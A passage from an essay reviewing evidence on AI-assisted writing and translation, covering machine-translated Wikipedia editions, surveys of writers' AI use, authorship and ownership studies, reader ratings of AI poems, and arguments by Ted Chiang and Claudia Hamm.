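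Access also depends on someone being able to tell whether the translation is good. A representative of Ailaysa, which sells AI translation to publishers, said in Publishers Weekly (2025) that even 99% accuracy wouldn't be enough, because a 300-page book would still have 900 wrong words. Its competitor GlobeScribe mentioned 98%, which would leave 1,800 by the same arithmetic. Both companies say human translators remain essential, but paying one to check the translation brings back some of the cost that kept the book untranslated.

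Automatic checks may not replace a specialist. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had specialists assess models' translations of Galen, a physician who wrote in Greek under the Roman Empire, and compared their assessments with seven automatic measures. The measures agreed moderately well with the specialists when the translations varied widely in quality, but none could distinguish between the good ones. A reader without Greek could use such a score to avoid a terrible translation, but not to tell whether a fairly good one had the right dosage.

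### Wikipedias in small languages

Wikipedia shows what can happen when hardly anyone is available to check machine translations. It has editions in more than 300 languages, some with only a handful of active editors, and anyone can paste in a machine translation of an English article. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that volunteers working on editions in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers are among the few people able to make such estimates.

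The same article reports that when Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, he found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all of its roughly 1,500 articles, and a growing number had used machine translation. He deleted most of the articles. He later asked Wikipedia to close the edition, and its language committee agreed.

The argument that a poor translation is better than none is weaker for the Greenlandic Wikipedia than for novels. Most people who speak Greenlandic can read the same facts in Danish, so the main reason to have an encyclopaedia in Greenlandic is the language itself. Bad articles can also make later translations worse. Wikipedia may be one of the largest online collections of text in a language with few speakers, and developers train language models on it. A model can then learn Greenlandic partly from another program's mistakes,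 and volunteers who paste in its translations may add more.

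## Novelists, ghostwriters, students and office workers: writing as labour or as self-expression

For many novelists, as for a Wikipedia in Greenlandic, the language is a large part of the point. They want to have written the novel, not just to have one with their name on it. Plenty of other people would never write another report if they could get the result without writing one. These groups differ a lot, but many people who use models keep some writing for themselves and delegate the rest, and people who refuse to use them often have reasons unrelated to the pleasure of writing. It is therefore too simple to say that some people lose something when a model writes for them and others don't.

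### Who uses AI to write

Researchers have surveyed several groups, but with different questions and recruitment methods. Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed published novelists in Britain, and the university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* summarises her report. Bernoff (2025), in *A.I. and the Writing Profession*, surveyed writing professionals and, separately, fiction authors for the agency Gotham Ghostwriters. TEXT (2026), a research centre at Aarhus University, compared Danish communication professionals with high-school students. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* covers American adults.

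| Group | Participants | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| British novelists | 258, nine in ten with traditional publishers | Do you use AI in your writing process? | 33% do |
| Fiction authors | 291, through newsletters and writers' organisations | How often do you use AI for writing, editing or research? | 42% at least sometimes, 49% never |
| Writing professionals | 1,190, through the same channels | The same | 61% at least sometimes, 22% never |
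| Danish communication professionals | 155, through a consultancy on rhetoric | Do you use AI in your work? | 92% do |
| Danish high-school students | 364, through mailing lists and an academy for talented pupils | Do you use AI in your schoolwork? | 78% do |
| American adults | A general poll in 2026 | How often do you use AI to write? | 51% never, 17% at least weekly |

These percentages are not comparable enough to rank the groups. A consultancy's contacts may be unusually keen on new tools, and some surveys count using AI to look up a fact, while others don't. Only the American poll sampled a general population, and about half of its respondents never use AI to write, down from 60% in August 2025, so the older surveys probably understate current use.

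The surveys are more useful for comparing people who answered the same questions. In Bernoff's survey, fiction authors were almost as likely as other writing professionals to use AI every day (23% and 26%). The two groups differ mostly because more fiction authors never use it. One author who uses it daily explained that a person can write about a book a year, "and I have ideas for 60 books at least". This author also wants to express something, but it seems to be the invented worlds more than the sentences.

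Ghostwriters write in someone else's voice, so the voice at risk is usually the client's. Of the book ghostwriters in the survey, 68% used AI at least sometimes. One of them uploads more than ten hours of client interviews to a model, which helps with the outline and with matching the client's tone. Very few professionals of any kind, about 4% of the whole group, admitted to publishing a model's text without significant editing. One page of the report gives the figure as 7% of writing professionals, but that is the share among those who used AI, because the survey put the question only to them.

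People who think they write badly don't seem to be the main users. In the earlier American poll, the share who never used AI to write hardly varied with how well people thought they wrote, according to YouGov. It varied much more with age, from 43% of those under 30 to 76% of those aged 65 and over. Someone can write well and hate doing it, so the poll's figures on ability don't measure enjoyment.

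### What people keep for themselves

Anthropic (2025) had its model Claude interview 1,250 people about how they use AI at work. The company recruited them through platforms that pay people for small online tasks, though everyone had another main job. The 1,000 people in the general group of workers wanted to keep the tasks that defined their profession and delegate routine ones. A pastor, for example, hoped to spend less time on administration and more with people.

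The interviews also included 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals, about half of them writers. The scientists mostly used AI for reviewing literature, coding and writing papers, and kept hypotheses and experiments for themselves. A novelist who used AI only for research would do roughly the opposite, delegating the fact-finding and keeping the prose. But what people delegate depends on what a model can do as well as on what they value. The scientists said they would like AI to generate hypotheses and design experiments but didn't yet trust it to, so they weren't necessarily keeping that work because they loved it.

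All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, yet some admitted that they hadn't. One artist put the division at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". Across the interviews, 65% of participants said AI mainly worked with them rather than doing tasks for them. In Anthropic's separate data on real conversations with Claude, only 47% of tasks fitted that description. Anthropic acknowledges that participants might have misjudged their own habits, but the gap doesn't prove it because the people and the measures differ. Anthropic also sells the technology it was studying and used its own model to conduct the interviews.

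Students don't fit easily into either category, because a school essay may be an exercise rather than a product anyone needs or a form of self-expression. In the Danish survey, 30% of students said AI had made them less productive, while none of the communication professionals did. One student wrote, "I feel a little dumber every time I use it." A professional benefits from getting an acceptable press release in half the time, but a student who gets an acceptable essay that quickly may have skipped the practice, which could be why some students didn't count it as productive. The survey had no question about whether students liked writing, and it included an unusual number of high achievers, who may worry more than their classmates about missing practice.

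### Different people or different tasks?

In interviews described in NYU Tandon's *Rivalry as a Craft*, a screenwriter said that letting AI do the work "would make me miserable inside", while a paralegal said that people who don't use it are at a serious disadvantage. Their views may differ because of what they write, not because they are different kinds of people. The screenwriter was talking about scripts and the paralegal probably about legal documents, and either might feel differently about the other's work. Comparisons between professions are hard to interpret for the same reason. Bernoff found that 73% of public relations professionals used AI, compared with 44% of journalists, but the two groups also write different things.

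It is more informative to look at how the same people feel about different tasks. Collett asked the British novelists about several uses of AI:

| Use of AI | Novelists who felt "extremely negative" about it |
|---|---|
| Writing a whole novel | 97% |
| Writing short sections of one | 87% |
| Editing text | 43% |
| Finding general facts or information | 30% |

No more than 30% of these novelists can have been extremely negative about every use in the table. Most objected to some uses more than others, and the share who were extremely negative falls sharply between having a model write a short passage and having it edit one. But only about 8% used AI to edit text they had written without it, and many considered editing a deeply creative part of the work.

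In *Has AI cost academia the joy of text?* (Magne, 2026), Sarah Hooper, a lecturer at the University of West London, distinguishes between writing she enjoys and writing she delegates. She loves writing with a fountain pen, making spelling mistakes and waiting for a thought to form. She also uses AI for reports, feedback and administrative texts, because it "lessens the pain". Hooper would therefore answer yes to a survey question about whether she enjoys writing and to one about whether she delegates it.

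Many people who delegate none of their writing object to AI for reasons other than their attachment to writing. Among the writing professionals who didn't use AI, 94% were very concerned that companies train models on copyrighted text without permission, and 85% were very concerned about energy and water use. Every fiction author in Bernoff's survey who didn't use AI thought it unfair to train models on their work without asking. Someone with that objection has as much reason to refuse a model's help with a parking appeal as with a novel, so we can't infer from their refusal whether they would miss writing the appeal.

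The evidence therefore suggests that what people delegate to models depends more on the task than on their personality, although a large group rejects models on principle. None of these surveys tested this properly. Researchers could do so by asking each person how much they value 20 kinds of writing and recording which ones they delegate. If the task matters more than personality, people should mostly agree on which kinds to write themselves.

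### People who type to speak

Some people who can't speak converse by typing on augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) devices, which speak or display what they type. AAC users typically produce 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 in ordinary speech. A 15-word joke takes six seconds to say at 150 words a minute but a full minute to type at 15, and by then the others may be talking about something else.

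A model's suggestions can make an AAC user's wording less personal while giving them more control over when they speak. Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026), in *I, Robot?*, cite earlier work in which some users accepted less authorship when short of time, while others worried about authenticity. The right choice may differ between a dinner party and a wedding speech, even for the same person.

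Weinberg, who has relied on AAC for more than a decade, tried to avoid the trade-off by training a model on his own words. He logged his conversations for seven months, removed expressions he didn't want the model to produce unprompted, and then used its suggestions for three months. Although the model learned from his real words and picked up his multicultural way of talking, it still misrepresented him. He had sworn less and avoided certain jokes while he knew he was recording himself, so it learned from a politer version of him. It also sometimes suggested intimate details in the wrong company. This is one person's experience, and he helped design the system and types on a full keyboard, so other AAC users may fare differently.

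### Whether the text feels like one's own

Writers can keep their name on a text without feeling that it is theirs. Draxler, Werner and colleagues called this the "AI ghostwriter effect" in a 2024 paper on two experiments, with 30 and 96 participants. People mostly didn't feel they owned the texts a model had written for them, but they didn't name the model as the author either. Having more influence over the text made it feel more like their own, but matching the model's output to their personal style did not.

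More recent work separates ownership from voice. In *TombWriter* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026), five experienced writers spent three days working on their own stories with a tool that keeps plot and prose apart. The writers described the characters and scenes, and a model proposed "beats" (short descriptions of what happens next), which they could accept, steer or rewrite. The model turned the beats into prose only at the end.

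All five said the story was theirs, but several said it didn't sound like them. One "felt really in control up until the last step," when the prose appeared. Another tested ownership by asking, "If not for me, would this exist?" That test is too easy, since someone who commissions a portrait or types a one-line prompt would also pass it. These writers had a stronger claim because they had decided who the characters were and what they did.

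This may also explain why they felt more ownership than the people in Draxler and colleagues' experiments, who had much less to decide. The evidence for this difference is only tentative, since the TombWriter study had five participants, all of whom had used AI writing tools before. A sense of ownership also may not be enough to persuade professionals to use the technology. Andersson and Elmqvist mention a seven-month study of playwrights who felt that the creative effort was entirely their own, yet mostly rejected the technology for writing plays.

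In a larger experiment on office writing, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (*Who Owns the Text?*, 2026) asked 176 paid participants from the recruitment site Prolific to write three texts. They wrote an email without AI, a proposal with a button that suggested the next sentence, and a cover letter with a similar button presented as "Emma", a writing coach. They then rated how much each text felt like their own, how responsible they felt for it, and how personally and emotionally connected they felt to it. The table compares the two assisted texts with the email. The first three rows use seven-point scales.

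| | Proposal with plain suggestions | Cover letter with "Emma" |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of ownership | −1.03 | −0.85 |
| Mental effort | −0.88 | −0.91 |
| Quality, as raters judged it | −0.28 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Share of the final text that came from AI | 31% | 28% |

So people saved effort but lost some of the feeling that the text was theirs, even though they had asked for every suggestion and written more than two-thirds of the words. The size of the loss is uncertain because nobody wrote a proposal or a cover letter unaided. People might feel less attached to a proposal about software features than to an email, regardless of the tools they use. That explanation works less well for the cover letter, which is about the writer.

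For half of the participants, the model imitated the style of a sample of their writing. Their sense of ownership was 0.43 points higher, which recovers roughly half of the loss. Draxler and colleagues found no such benefit. Perhaps a familiar style helps when a model adds single sentences to someone's draft, but not when it writes the whole draft.

The people with personalised suggestions also accepted more of them, by about five percentage points of the final text, so they felt more like the author despite contributing less of the wording. Designers who want users to feel good about a tool will probably welcome this result, but LessWrong's moderators probably wouldn't, because they already think authors are poor judges of which words they stand behind. A sense of ownership is worth having, but it gives other people only weak evidence of what the writer did.

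### Whether readers want a human author

Readers may not share writers' attachment to human prose. In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) in which people with graduate training in creative writing competed with models at imitating well-known authors. The judges read passages of up to 450 words without knowing who had written them. Expert judges strongly preferred the human imitations when the models worked from prompts alone, but they preferred ChatGPT's passages after the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on each author's books.

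The human competitors were also imitating the authors, so this striking result doesn't show that a model writes better than the authors themselves. A model that has processed every book by an author has an advantage at imitation. Mirowski and colleagues note that writers find imitation contrived, since most are trying to find a voice of their own. 450 words is about a page and a half, too little to show whether a model can sustain a novel.

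Other experiments give readers the same text with different labels. In a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, 696 people rated poems by famous poets and poems that ChatGPT had written in their styles. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the poems, told others that AI had, and told the rest nothing. Those told nothing tended to rate ChatGPT's poems higher than the poets' own. But participants who were told that AI had written the poems gave them lower ratings than those who were told a person had, whoever the real author was. Raj, Berg and Seamans found a similar drop in ratings for creative writing across 16 experiments with more than 27,000 people.

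It may seem that readers can't both prefer AI writing and mark it down. They can if a rating has two parts:

$$\text{rating} = q + a$$

Here, *q* is how good the words seem, and *a* is what a reader adds for believing that a person wrote them. Suppose *q* is 5.2 for a model's poem and 5.0 for a human poem, and human authorship adds 0.5. In a blind test, readers have no reason to add more for one poem than for the other, so the model's poem wins by 0.2. This result doesn't show that readers don't care about human authorship, because with honest labels the human poem wins by 5.5 to 5.2. Testing the same poem under each label keeps *q* constant and measures only *a*, so it can't show that people write better than models.

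Beliefs about the author can also distort a blind test if readers guess who wrote each text, as the readers of translated novels may have done.

Whether it is prejudiced to rate a poem lower because it is labelled as AI-written depends on what people are rating. If the label lowers their opinion of the poem's rhythm, that is a mistake, because the sounds haven't changed. It is more reasonable for the label to affect how moving they find a poem about losing a child. Part of what moves readers may be the thought that someone felt this, much as the value of a veteran's account depends on its author having served.

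Ratings also don't show what people will buy. The novelist Tracy Chevalier, quoted by the University of Cambridge, expects many readers to choose cheap AI novels, as shoppers choose machine-made jumpers over hand-knitted ones. Kevin Duffy of Bluemoose Books plans to put an "AI free" stamp on his covers and let the public decide. The stamp can only help if readers value human authorship when they are paying, and nobody in these experiments had to pay.

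### Ted Chiang's argument about choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known case against AI art in "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", a 2024 essay for *The New Yorker*. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Art results from making a great many choices.
2. Someone who writes a 10,000-word story makes something like 10,000 choices, because nearly every word is one.
3. Someone who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100.
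4. If the model then produces 10,000 words, it has to fill in the rest, either with an average of the choices other writers have made or by imitating a particular writer.
5. Neither is likely to produce interesting art.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' results don't refute the argument, because it doesn't depend on whether readers can tell the difference. A model fine-tuned on a novelist's books relies on choices the novelist made years earlier. The passage it writes may contain many good choices, but the person who asked for it made few of them.

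Chiang accepts that people rarely stop at one prompt, and that rejecting drafts, asking for changes and rewriting paragraphs by hand are all choices. He is willing to count as art the work of the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at the 20 he exhibited. But he doubts that AI companies want to build tools for people like Miller, because the main selling point of these programs is that users get far more out than they put in.

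A writer who only selects among a model's drafts leaves most of the choices to the model, however long the selecting takes. Picking the best of 1,000 drafts narrows the possibilities about as much as answering ten yes-or-no questions, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while a story involves thousands of decisions. Rewriting adds the writer's own choices much faster. So does dictation, because someone who talks through a whole draft before a model tidies it has already made thousands of them.

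But counting choices ignores how much each one matters. Deciding that the narrator is lying matters more than choosing between "big" and "large". The writers who used TombWriter made the large decisions and left the small ones to the model, which seems a respectable way to create a plot, but they found that the prose no longer sounded like them. Chiang's argument is strongest for work whose value lies in the small choices, such as a poem or a novel with a distinctive narrator, and weaker for a thriller that people read to find out who did it.

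Some writers also think that large choices come out of small ones. Stephen May, a historical novelist who took part in Collett's research, worries that AI will remove the "friction" and "pain" a first draft needs and leave a worse book. A writer who struggles over a line of dialogue may discover that a character would never say it, and change the plot. Someone who approves a plot and then asks AI for finished prose has fewer chances to make such discoveries.

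### When the act is the purpose

The German literary translator Claudia Hamm thinks the value of writing doesn't depend on the result at all. "The act itself is the purpose," she says in DW's *In this AI age, I still write my own articles* (2024), adding that writers who didn't want to write could live much less precariously. If she is right about her own writing, a better model gives her no more reason to delegate it.

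Her argument doesn't imply that other people should do their own writing. Many people write only because a job, a school or a government office requires it, and the act of writing has no value to them for some of that work. If a model can produce an acceptable expenses policy, the person who would have written it may lose nothing. Any loss would fall on readers, as with office email.

Hamm rejects the compromise that people who like writing should do it themselves and everyone else should leave it to AI. She objects that companies trained their models on millions of texts without paying for them, and she compares text-generating AI to a stolen car, which is still stolen even if someone enjoys driving it to Paris. Disliking writing doesn't answer this objection, so people who find it a burden would have to defend the training itself or use a model whose makers had permission to train on the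 texts.

The compromise also assumes that people know in advance which writing they would miss. Sharon Vince, one of the academics who wrote with Hooper, uses AI for writing that is urgent or unappealing, such as working out how to broaden the methods in a research proposal. She follows the rules and doesn't regard it as cheating, but it has often left her "feeling flat and unfulfilled", and she suspects she is losing part of the background her ideas come from. Viktoria Magne has lost trust in her own voice, although she writes in a second language and might seem to have more to gain from AI. She asks, "If AI can write better than me, why even start?" Neither wants to give up AI entirely. Vince now tries to save it for burdensome tasks, and Magne puts off polishing a draft until she has worked out what she thinks.
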